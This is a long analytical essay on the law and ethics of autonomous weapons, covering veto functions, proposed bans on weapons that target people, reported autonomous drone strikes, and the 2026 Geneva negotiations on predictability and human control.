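A weapon that searches for targets may keep searching after a veto. For example, a loitering munition might spare an ambulance, then fly on and kill a baker in a van that it would otherwise never have reached. Galliott and Scholz's design avoids this problem if the weapon has only one target and aborting ends the attack. A loitering munition would also have to end its attack after a veto to guarantee that the veto left nobody worse off.

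In a rule of the form "strike x unless y", designers may also make x broader because they have y. "Strike tanks unless there is a red cross nearby" adds a safeguard to a tank profile. "Strike any vehicle unless it looks civilian" has the same form, but the AI is effectively choosing the targets. Few people would accept a weapon that struck every vehicle it found, so this weapon should be compared with not using the weapon at all. By that comparison, civilians are worse off if the AI fails to recognise their vehicle as civilian.

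The smart mine has the same problem. If a mine is already in the ground, adding a veto that stops it from detonating when it detects a civilian can only make it safer for civilians. But most states have agreed not to lay anti-personnel mines. If one of them started again because of the veto, a missed detection could kill someone who would otherwise have crossed a field without mines. The negotiators therefore had a good reason to reject the argument, however well the sensors worked.

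### More attacks

Moyes also worries that commanders who know little about an area will attack anyway because they expect the weapon to deal with the uncertainty. The veto might then lead to more strikes overall.

Suppose a veto prevents a share d of the civilian harm that attacks would cause without it. If the attacks are otherwise alike, total harm returns to its old level only when an army launches 1/(1 − d) times as many. If d is 80%, the army would have to launch five times as many attacks, which seems unlikely.

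But suppose the software detects 80% of the marked ambulances and other objects on its list, and the listed objects account for only a quarter of civilian harm. The veto then prevents just 20% of civilian harm, and launching 25% more attacks would cancel that benefit. Even fewer extra attacks would cancel it if they were in towns, where each attack is more dangerous.

No published evidence shows that a veto has had this effect. But Athena AI (2023) advertises "accelerated and more robust military decision cycles" and support for joint fires (coordinated strikes by different forces). Faster decisions are not necessarily worse, but an army that buys a tool partly for speed may well use it to carry out more strikes.

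### Being recognisable in order to be spared

The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but a veto protects only those that match something on its list. Moyes fears that relying on a veto would put the burden on civilians to identify themselves and take responsibility away from commanders. Even an ambulance may fail to match, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are not always visible. A painted cross, for example, may not show up on a heat or radar sensor.

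*A next generation protective emblem* discusses a new emblem for fully autonomous warfare, with encryption and authentication to guard against misuse. The emblem could help hospitals and ambulance services, but it would do little for a family fleeing in an ordinary car.

If a weapon reliably holds fire when it detects an emblem, soldiers have a reason to fake that emblem. Moyes thinks this could endanger the status of the red cross and red crescent. Galliott and Scholz reply that such deception is already illegal and that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They add that their weapon holds fire only for protected objects that the planners did not expect. If planners have established that the cross on an ammunition depot is fake, they can still order the strike. This works for a cross painted a week earlier, but less well for a flag that someone unrolls after launch. Genuine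 medics may suffer more from such deception than the attacker, who loses one strike each time, if soldiers stop trusting the emblem.

An enemy might instead try to make a real emblem unrecognisable to the software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a speed-limit sign every time. In another experiment, a program that first had to locate the sign in the scene recognised it correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that fooling such programs at many distances and angles would be difficult, but that the question needs more research.

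### Two profiles at once

A commander using a weapon with a veto has to understand both what triggers the weapon and what stops it. Suppose the software mistakes a supply lorry in a column of 20 tanks for an ambulance and spares every tank within 50 metres of it. As the lorry moves along the column, which tanks the weapon can strike keeps changing. Moyes warns that any veto beyond the most basic would soon resemble a target profile that changes during use.

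A weapon whose AI can veto a strike is less dangerous to civilians than one that learns new targets, provided that a veto ends the attack. The commander's main difficulty is predicting the military gain, because the weapon may hold fire on many of the tanks it is meant to strike.

Moyes describes an easier case where a ship's missile-defence system stops firing if radar shows that an aircraft will cross its line of fire. He thinks this could be manageable because the setting is comparatively controlled and protected objects are likely to appear in only a few identifiable ways. His condition is that the crew does not treat the veto as a reason to leave the system running continuously or supervise it less.

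Even this veto could kill a ship's crew, because a false detection would make the ship hold fire while a missile approaches. A navy would need to decide in advance how long the system should hold fire and who could override it.

### The rule against relying on the veto

In Article 36's 2019 paper, Moyes proposes a rule that users must not assume, when making legal judgements, that a weapon will identify civilians and avoid harming them. He bases this on the duty to verify targets in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. In effect, commanders would estimate civilian harm as if the AI could not hold fire.

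Suppose a commander expects a strike near a clinic to kill four civilians, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the veto would prevent the strike. Counting on the veto would reduce the expected deaths to 0.8. Under the proposed rule, the commander must assume four deaths, and cannot attack if that would be excessive for the expected military gain.

This rule is a good answer to the worry about extra attacks. If commanders follow it, the veto cannot make additional attacks lawful, because they will launch only attacks they could have justified without it. The rule also largely preserves the presumption of civilian status, because the commander must count people near the target whether or not the software would recognise them. It exposes disguised target selection too, because a weapon that strikes "any vehicle unless it looks civilian" has to be lawful as a weapon that strikes any vehicle.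 A smart mine would have to be acceptable as an ordinary mine, and the Mine Ban Treaty already prohibits anti-personnel mines for the states that joined it.

The rule does not stop enemies from faking emblems, because they respond to what the weapon does, not to how its user estimates harm. It also does not fully deal with a munition that keeps searching after a veto. When judging the attack, the commander would have to consider everything in the area that the munition might eventually reach, including the baker's van, not just the targets it would probably find first.

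Someone who judges weapons by results could also object that the rule makes commanders ignore good evidence. Even if trials showed that a veto prevented 99% of wrongful strikes, the rule might forbid an attack that would save many soldiers at little risk to civilians. Commanders would still have to allow for false vetoes when estimating the military gain, so they would count the veto's mistakes without crediting it for the wrongful strikes it prevents.

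This asymmetry is reasonable while nobody has published detection rates, and even a good rate from trials may not hold elsewhere. It would be less justified if a veto had a long record in a setting that changes little, which is most likely for the ship's system. The rule should also let commanders prefer a weapon with a veto to an otherwise identical one without it. A strict reading might prevent even that, because commanders with this preference are assuming that the veto sometimes works.

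Enforcing the rule may be the hardest part, because estimates of civilian harm are rough and commanders who trust the veto may lower theirs without realising it. An army could check for this by showing two groups of officers the same proposed attacks and telling only one group that the weapon has a veto. If officers are following the rule, both groups should approve about the same number of attacks. Galliott and Scholz's weapon would also log each veto for later review, and a rise in genuine vetoes could mean that planners had begun to rely on them.

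## Weapons that select people

A sentry gun that fires at any person who enters a fenced zone has a trigger that users can easily understand. They can also limit its area and duration, because it stays in one place and they can switch it off. Moyes would still ban it, even though it could satisfy both of the duties he wants the law to place on users.

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Maya Brehm, argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC recommends the same. Apart from the ban on anti-personnel mines, no treaty yet contains such a rule. Brehm's proposal is not limited to lethal weapons, so it could also cover a sentry gun that fires rubber bullets.

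### Korea, Libya and Ukraine

In 2023 Moyes told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people autonomously, but that nobody was using them that way. The same gun is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides on each shot.

Sharkey told the committee about REDOWL, a device that located snipers by sound and could immediately turn and shoot back. He said nobody deployed it, because a ricochet could trigger it and it might have shot a friendly soldier who fired at the sniper.

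The evidence that the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, has operated autonomously is thin. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya raised the possibility that it had done so there, but the panel did not establish that it had killed anyone, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon that forces affiliated with Libya's Government of National Accord "reportedly" used. Sharkey called it "apparently fully autonomous" and believed that there had been tests in Turkey and Syria, but said he had no real evidence. Later claims that it was the first autonomous weapon to kill a person go further than the panel did.

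A more specific claim emerged in June 2026, when Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) dates the test to 2024. By his account, as relayed by Glavcom, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched a set area in "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

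In *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins quotes Kokhanovskyi as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". Anyone can understand that trigger, but it cannot accurately describe the result. If each quadcopter destroyed itself on impact, as most attack drones in Ukraine do, ten quadcopters could hit at most ten things. It is also unclear what the other quadcopters hit.

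The evidence is too weak to call these killings confirmed. The account comes from a man whose company makes the drones, there is no recording of the attack, and other weapons could have killed soldiers on an active front. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування* reports a similar caution from the technology site Ars Technica, which added that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. Kokhanovskyi himself said there had been no large-scale use because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but he added that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

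### Who may be shot

The law allows attackers to target members of the enemy's armed forces, members of organised armed groups who have a continuous combat role, and civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must spare anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender or who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness.

A sensor can rarely establish whether a person is taking part in the fighting or surrendering. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for personal gain, soldiers are not allowed to attack him as a participant in the fighting. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, soldiers are allowed to attack him for as long as he is taking part, yet the two thieves could look identical. Even an agreed signal such as a white flag can be ambiguous. Some states, including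 France and Belgium, interpret it as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may also produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise it.

Fencing off the zone does not solve the problem. Brehm calls fencing a "work-around" and worries that people inside the fence will have to prove that they are not targets. A shepherd who ignores a warning sign is still a civilian, and so is a child who cannot read it. On the Korean border, the gun would also fire at a defector walking south.

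Limits on area and time made the tank recogniser much easier to justify over an empty desert, but they help less when the targets are people. Suppose a commander knows that an area holds only enemy soldiers and activates the weapon for ten minutes. All of them may be lawful targets at the start, but the first explosion may wound some and persuade others to surrender, and the weapon must not strike either group.

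The ICRC is particularly concerned about swarms, because several drones may find the same wounded soldier, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Drones that usually recognise wounded soldiers can still leave few survivors when an army uses them on a large scale. If each drone recognises that a soldier is wounded and spares him 90% of the time, and ten drones find him one after another, his chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, assuming their errors are independent. If each spares him 99% of the time, his chance is about 90%. Errors may not be independent, since drones with the same software may make the same mistake, and his chance would then be closer to that of surviving a single drone.

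This is a strong argument against weapons that exist or are likely soon. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The argument is weaker as a permanent objection, because it depends partly on what machines can recognise.

### Whether a machine could do better

Soldiers also shoot the wrong people. They may be frightened or exhausted, and some intend to kill civilians, as Russian drone pilots have in the "human safari". A machine has no life to protect, so an army could program it to hold fire until someone shot at it. If it killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths.

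Some developers claim that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a remote pilot in combat, according to International Business Times. But these drones learn broad categories such as "person" or "military truck", and even perfect precision in finding people would not establish whether a drone may lawfully kill them. REDOWL suggests that weapons that wait for someone to shoot first could also select the wrong person. Its designers had a clear hostile act as the trigger but could not reliably connect it to the right person.

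Brehm dismisses the idea of a machine that can tell combatants from civilians as an imaginary "techno-fix", because applying law is not the same as running a computation. This is a good objection to the claim that software could make the legal judgement, but it doesn't address whether machines would spare more civilians than soldiers do. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a machine did so, and such a trial would be hard to run because volunteers acting out a surrender may not behave like people who fear for their lives.

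A better machine would also lose the sentry gun's main virtue, which is that users can easily understand its trigger. That trigger is "any person", with no exceptions. To separate fighters from civilians, the wounded and the surrendering, engineers would probably need to use machine learning to build a profile from posture, clothing, movement and many other features. Users would then face the same difficulties as with the tank recogniser, with categories that are far less stable than "tank". An army will therefore struggle to find a trigger that might discriminate and that its soldiers also understand.

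### Bias in the profile

Software that sorts people into targets and non-targets may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Moyes warned the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that training data could lead a weapon to treat skin colour, age or sex as a sign of being a combatant. People have made this mistake without AI. Moyes said the American drone programme had sometimes counted men aged roughly 16 to 70 as military casualties because they were near a strike.

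Suppose a village has 200 inhabitants, including 60 men in that age range, six of whom are fighters. A profile that matched all 60 men would include every fighter, but 54 of its matches (90%) would be civilians. It would look better in tests than a profile that matched everyone, because it would exclude the women, children and oldest men, but all its errors would fall on civilian men in that age range.

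Article 36 makes a related point about "signature strikes", in which American drones attacked groups of unidentified men whose behaviour resembled that of terrorists. People controlled those drones, so the strikes were not autonomous, but the men became targets because they fitted a description. Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warns that military AI can amplify existing discrimination in ways that are hard to detect.

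Bias is a good reason to distrust any particular profile of people, but a weaker reason to ban all of them. Testers can measure false matches separately for men and women, or for people with different skin colours, just as they can for buses and cranes. Engineers can sometimes correct the problems that tests reveal. Outsiders could seldom check the results because armies keep their data secret, but a treaty might require disclosure instead of a ban. The argument about bias does not apply to the sentry gun, which fires at everyone regardless of group.

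### Reducing people to data

Moyes's most basic objection would apply even to an accurate, unbiased weapon that killed only lawful targets. He told the committee there was something "fundamentally dehumanising" about reducing people to points of data and killing them without a human engaging with the decision to use force against each of them. Brehm quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, who said in 2016 that the victims become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

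The law permits soldiers to kill an enemy combatant but seldom obliges them to, which leaves room for mercy. Brehm argues that those who decide on an attack must keep exercising discretion, even over someone who fits the description of a target. The marines used that discretion when they let the men with the coffin pass, but a person facing the sentry gun has nobody to appeal to.

The obvious objection is that if dignity requires someone to think about each victim before killing them, it rules out most of modern warfare. An artillery crew that shells a trench five kilometres away does not consider the individual soldiers in it either, and none of them can appeal to the gunners. A drone pilot who chases a civilian for sport does consider that person individually, but such a cruel decision is hardly more dignified than a mechanical one.

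Defenders can narrow the argument to whether someone has judged that there is a reason to kill now. The gunners have made that judgment about this trench, and they would need a new reason to attack it tomorrow. The sentry gun fires on any person in the wrong place for as long as it is on, and nobody considers whether killing still serves a purpose. The difference is real but smaller than the talk of zeros and ones suggests, and a commander who reviewed the gun's orders every hour would reduce it further. The rest of the argument is a moral conviction about how people may be killed. Evidence about error rates cannot refute that conviction or show how many extra wrongful deaths would be acceptable in order to respect it, and neither Moyes nor Brehm offers a figure.

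### Acting before armies adopt them

Moyes presents the ban as a precaution. Societies have long had the technology to target people automatically and have mostly chosen not to use it. He thinks that restraint will be easier to preserve than to recover after armies have invested in the weapons.

States have banned weapons before they were in wide use, as they did with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in 1995. The ICRC says its proposed ban reflects present practice, in which autonomous weapons strike objects rather than people. If Kokhanovskyi's account is true, that practice already has an exception, and his report of talks about the Ukrainian rule suggests there may be others.

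The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals will find it increasingly easy to obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, who told NPR that some autonomous weapons were already "easy to purchase or even to create". But if such weapons are easy to make from commercial parts, a treaty between states will not keep them from a criminal gang. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 contained a minicomputer that Nvidia does not sell in Russia but that buyers can find on resale markets. A ban could still keep armies from developing refined versions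 that others would copy or steal.

A precautionary ban would also put civilians at greater risk if machines eventually prove better than soldiers at sparing them. States could amend the treaty, but this may take decades if negotiators need everyone's consent. For now the risk looks low. According to Glavcom, Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that human control remains more effective as well as more ethical. A precautionary ban would be much harder to justify if good trials began to show the opposite.

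### Lord Hamilton's question

Lord Hamilton, a member of the committee, asked Moyes whether he would still ban a gun that killed invading troops on the Korean border if North Korea developed an identical one. Moyes replied, "Yes, I think so." He accepted that there was a military case for such a gun, but said much the same case existed for anti-personnel mines.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so South Korea might give up a weapon that its enemy kept. But it would lose fairly little by giving up sentry guns. Defensive guns on opposite sides of a border do not fight each other, so a northern gun gives the South no special need for one of its own. Southern troops who had to attack the northern gun could shell it, since it is an object. The South could also keep its guns and have a soldier approve each shot. Because the guns never move, a buried cable could connect them to the soldier,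 avoiding the radio jamming that can cut off a drone. The main loss would come in a mass attack, when there might be too many targets for the available operators.

Drones that hunt soldiers would be a harder case. If one army's drones could find and kill infantry after losing contact with their pilots, and the other army's could not, jamming would protect only the first army's soldiers. The second army would lose more soldiers because of its restraint. Supporters of the ban can point to alternatives, such as letting a pilot mark a person before the link fails, or using autonomous weapons only against vehicles. These would recover some of the lost advantage, but probably not all of it. Moyes's answer to Lord Hamilton is consistent, but it is much harder to accept in the Donbas than on the Korean border.

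### The people inside the tank

Critics of the ban also point out that when a weapon recognises and destroys a tank, it kills the crew of three or four as surely as the sentry gun would, and no human has considered them individually.

Article 36's 2019 work distinguishes between targeting people and harming them because they are inside or near a target. Brehm cites the ICRC's observation that weapons aimed at objects can kill people in buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft. She says that many of her objections apply to these weapons too, though limited circumstances may justify their use. She therefore considers a ban on targeting people necessary but insufficient.

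The argument from legal status supports her distinction well. An enemy tank usually remains a lawful target throughout an attack, while a person's status can change in seconds. This is a difference of degree, because a tank crew may also be trying to surrender.

The dignity argument supports it less obviously, since the crew die by the same process. But the crew can stop matching the profile by climbing out and walking away, whereas a person cannot stop having a human shape or body heat. Brehm makes a similar point about bias when she argues that selecting people by characteristics they cannot easily change, such as sex, is harder to justify than selecting them by insignia they choose to wear. This reply has limits too, because the crew may not know the weapon is coming.

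A manufacturer might blur the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects by saying that its drone targets rifles or motorcycles, and that any harm to the people carrying or riding them is incidental. A useful test would be whether the strike would still be worth making if nobody was there. Destroying an empty tank weakens the enemy, but few armies would use a drone to destroy an unattended rifle. A lorry carrying troops is a harder case because it has military value of its own. The ICRC's wording, which covers weapons "designed or used" to attack people directly, would help if an army used an anti-vehicle weapon against infantry. A 2019 German army position paper was narrower, covering weapons primarily intended for use against people. Brehm objects that this leaves out weapons with several purposes.

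None of these versions would have covered the strike in Zaporizhzhia, because the target was an object and the people killed were near it. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone was apparently aiming at propane tanks but hit a wall and exploded before reaching them, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The ICRC's separate proposal to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would have ruled out the attack, because a petrol station's propane tanks are ordinarily civilian.

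### No machine should decide to kill

Some critics would avoid the distinction between people and objects by forbidding machines to make any decision to kill. Sharkey told the committee that the key factor for him was delegating this decision to a machine. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said there is no place in the world for lethal autonomous weapons.

Someone who objects to all machine decisions to kill would agree with Moyes on banning the sentry gun and on allowing guns that shoot down mortar shells, which kill nobody when they work properly. They would disagree about weapons that target objects with people inside. Moyes would let an autonomous weapon destroy a crewed tank if its user understood what triggers it and had limited its area and duration tightly enough. The objector would reject that use even if the user understood the weapon fully and the tank was in an otherwise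 empty desert.

The wider view is simpler, and it treats the lives of tank crews and foot soldiers as equally important. But it would also prohibit weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as torpedoes that home in on the sound of a warship. Harpy would be unlawful too if a crew were operating the radar it attacked. States that own these weapons are unlikely to agree, and homing torpedoes have harmed far fewer civilians than landmines have.

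The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even if some people describe the machine as making decisions. If that is right, nobody has delegated a decision to kill, and the wider objection needs to be reworded. It could say that a person must decide to use force against each particular group of people who may die. This rule would allow a commander to pick out one tank and its crew, but not to send a weapon to search for any tank. Moyes requires such a decision only when the target is a person. For tanks, he accepts a commander who has never seen the tank the weapon will strike, provided the commander knows what else could trigger the weapon.

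## The Geneva text of 2026

Existing law does not expressly require commanders to know what will trigger their weapons. In 2026, governments meeting in Geneva nearly agreed on a similar provision, that autonomous weapons should be predictable and explainable, but dropped those words in the last two days of their talks.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a Group of Governmental Experts three years to draft elements of a possible instrument. The Group adopts its reports by consensus, which gives any state an effective veto, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes. Its 2026 report is not a treaty and creates no new legal duties.

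### The Red Cross formula and Article 36's duty

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The NGO Article 36 wants to require users to understand what triggers force, and to prohibit weapons that make this impossible.

The two proposals would often, but not always, lead to the same result. Engineers could read and explain Patriot's criteria in 2003, so the ICRC's ban might not have covered the system. But the crew that shot down the Tornado did not know what else would match those criteria, so Article 36's duty would have applied to them and to the army that trained them.

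The ICRC's formula could be the stricter one for a learned tank recogniser used over an empty desert. The user may know how the recogniser classifies everything likely to be there, which is enough on the reading that fits Moyes's argument. But nobody can say in detail which features produce a particular score. The ICRC's ban would therefore cover the recogniser if "explain" means naming those features, but not if it means telling the user which objects match.

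The ICRC's formula also covers effects, which depend on more than the trigger. A Harpy user can know exactly which radar signals will cause a strike and still not be able to predict whether patients will be beside the transmitter. Article 36 addresses this through its limits on area and duration.

### How the wording changed

Diplomats worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the Chair revised after each round of talks. One version told states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". By 18 December 2025 that clause had gone. In its place, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. (GGE on LAWS is the Group's usual abbreviation.)

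The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, discussed his changes online with observers on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). That month, Human Rights Watch asked him to restore the deleted clause, arguing that human control could not be meaningful without those qualities.

The December wording still required some predictability, since nobody can anticipate the effects of a wholly unpredictable weapon. It weakened the requirement for explainability more, because a commander can anticipate that a recogniser will wrongly match about 1% of lorries if testers have measured that rate, even if no one can say which lorries or why. The new wording was therefore better suited than the old to people who judge weapons by results.

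The words were back in the draft final report that the Chair circulated in July. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how a weapon operates and functions. The ICRC urged states to keep that requirement and the ban in paragraph 32 on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

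Delegates argued about these words during the Group's last week, which began on 31 August. Unofficial machine transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that Mexico and Peru wanted to keep them. Ukraine's delegate thought the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user wants a predictable and reliable weapon. Singapore said several states, including the United Arab Emirates, still had questions about the required standard, and it supported restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently".

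The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. She thought "traceable" was especially likely to mislead. Diplomats might take it to mean tracing a strike back to an accountable person, whereas engineers usually mean reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output. Britain preferred to mention only explainability, and to require that people who make decisions about developing and using a system can get an explanation of its behaviour.

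A government can legitimately resist a word if it cannot tell what the word would commit it to, but negotiators could have addressed this by defining the terms, as the British proposal shows. In den Bosch tried to do so. On the morning of 3 September he presented a revised draft that, according to a United Nations transcript, clarified what these concepts required. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. South Korea's delegate thought that states had already achieved their goal.

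The next evening, In den Bosch suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for running past a deadline. The report is therefore officially dated 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

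### From "understood" to "can be understood"

One requirement about understanding survived. The following week, In den Bosch told a preparatory committee that the report's risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

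In December the draft had asked states to ensure that people actually understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. In den Bosch changed this on 3 September, saying that understanding is difficult to ensure. No government can guarantee that every soldier understands a weapon, but the new wording covers much less. The British board of inquiry easily understood Patriot's criteria after the Tornado was lost, so the weapon's behaviour could be understood, but this didn't help the crew who had to decide whether to fire.

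Neither version refers to triggers. Effects and triggers are related, but an army can anticipate a weapon's overall effects without understanding what triggers it. In the invented example of 1,000 munitions, planners could forecast that about 95 would hit civilian vehicles without knowing which kinds were at risk. They could then argue that they had anticipated the effects and limited them by launching no more than 1,000. A duty to understand triggers would rule out that argument, because the planners would have to find out which kinds of civilian vehicle trigger the weapon.

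The July ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit appears to have survived, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts. The ban is limited because it applies only "as required" by existing law, and lawyers already disagree about how much uncertainty that law permits.

### Which weapons the text covers

The report describes an autonomous weapon by what it can do. Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the Group's understanding of this description in a statement included in a United Nations transcript. On that understanding, the description covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whenever anyone uses it and whatever its purpose or primary function.

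Harop would therefore fall under the rules even on a flight where an operator picks the target from the video. If weapons were instead classified by the mode they are in, a government could exempt one merely by adopting a doctrine that forbids its autonomous mode, which is reportedly how some American weapons remain "semi-autonomous". The wider description need not burden operators much, since a person who selects each target can easily show control.

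The text makes an exception for a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation of tanks. The exception does not apply when the weapon selects its own targets from a class. The text therefore covers Harpy and the tank recogniser, but probably not a drone that can only follow the truck its pilot marked. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

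### Control, area and time

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week the Chair changed this to "control and human judgement". According to a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Greece and Canada preferred the older phrase but were willing to accept the new one.

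Singapore objected to a related proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate cited air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving no time to intervene. Moyes would probably agree, since he accepts missile defence if its crews understand it and control where and when it is on. The ICRC also told the Group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

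If people can exercise all their control before launch, that control depends on what they know at that point. Bangladesh's delegate worried that wording about "direct or indirect" control would allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural". A strong requirement to understand the weapon would have been the best safeguard against this, but states weakened that part of the text.

The December draft also required states to limit a weapon's types of target, its duration and geographical scope of operation, and the number of strikes it could make by itself. By the last week, the reference to the number of strikes was missing. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back. The ICRC noted that the clause set no maximum area or time, and that some of the measures required only that a user be able to impose a limit. An army could comply by buying a weapon with an adjustable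 boundary and setting it around an entire province.

Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as ones that must all be applied together. Its delegate argued that the right combination depends on the circumstances, which is reasonable because a torpedo in the open ocean needs a different limit from a drone above a town. The ICRC agreed that details would vary but considered every measure necessary in some form. Human Rights Watch does not mention area and duration among the final cuts, so some limits on them probably remain. These limits are unlikely to include figures, since the earlier drafts had none.

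Under another clause in the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its "mission parameters" after launch, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to a paragraph on mission parameters, so this clause seems to have survived as well. Türkiye understood it to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised.

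That interpretation could leave out the case Moyes worries about most. Suppose a commander authorises a weapon to attack tanks in the northern sector for 40 minutes, and its recognition software learns in flight to classify tractors as tanks. The authorised target, sector and time are unchanged, but the weapon now strikes different objects. The clause would cover this only if "mission parameters" included the target profile the software applies.

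### People as targets

The July draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC asked states to add one. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The first part closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would extend the ban to weapons that use a camera or heat sensor to recognise people at a distance.

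The ICRC also repeated its call to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. In its example, a civilian bus that an army has used to carry soldiers may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon detects it. The December draft had referred only to "military objects", a term that could include the bus while the army was using it.

After the Review Conference in November, the ICRC was still asking for the ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch also reports that the September text covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The change matters to the ICRC's case because the ICRC fears that police will acquire such weapons, and police must follow stricter rules on force than soldiers in battle.

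### The Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or 55% of its 128 members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher total, from midway through the Review Conference in November. But the parties work by consensus, so a majority can't impose a decision. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that some countries had the power and others had the majority.

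Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss autonomous weapons would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, believed that these weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. China called for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain wanted to build on the September report and preserve the consensus behind it. Türkiye opposed using the Group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

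The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that about 100 countries had backed binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and to decide later whether it should be a treaty and how binding it should be.

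The parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". According to A News, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to begin treaty negotiations immediately and pointed to a resolution in which 163 states had called for an instrument.

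The result is better for campaigners than no mandate, but worse than the September text alone might have suggested. States now have a task and a deadline, but the governments that removed "predictable" and "explainable" in September can reject those words again. A treaty outside the convention would avoid their veto, but they could decline to join it, as the United States did with the Mine Ban Treaty.

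### Who decides what is sufficient

Restoring the deleted words would not settle how strict the requirement should be. The ICRC, Article 36 and several governments all qualify their requirements with "sufficiently" or "adequately". Some qualifier is necessary, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and a rule requiring perfect predictability would prohibit artillery. But states have not agreed on what counts as sufficient or adequate, or on who should judge.

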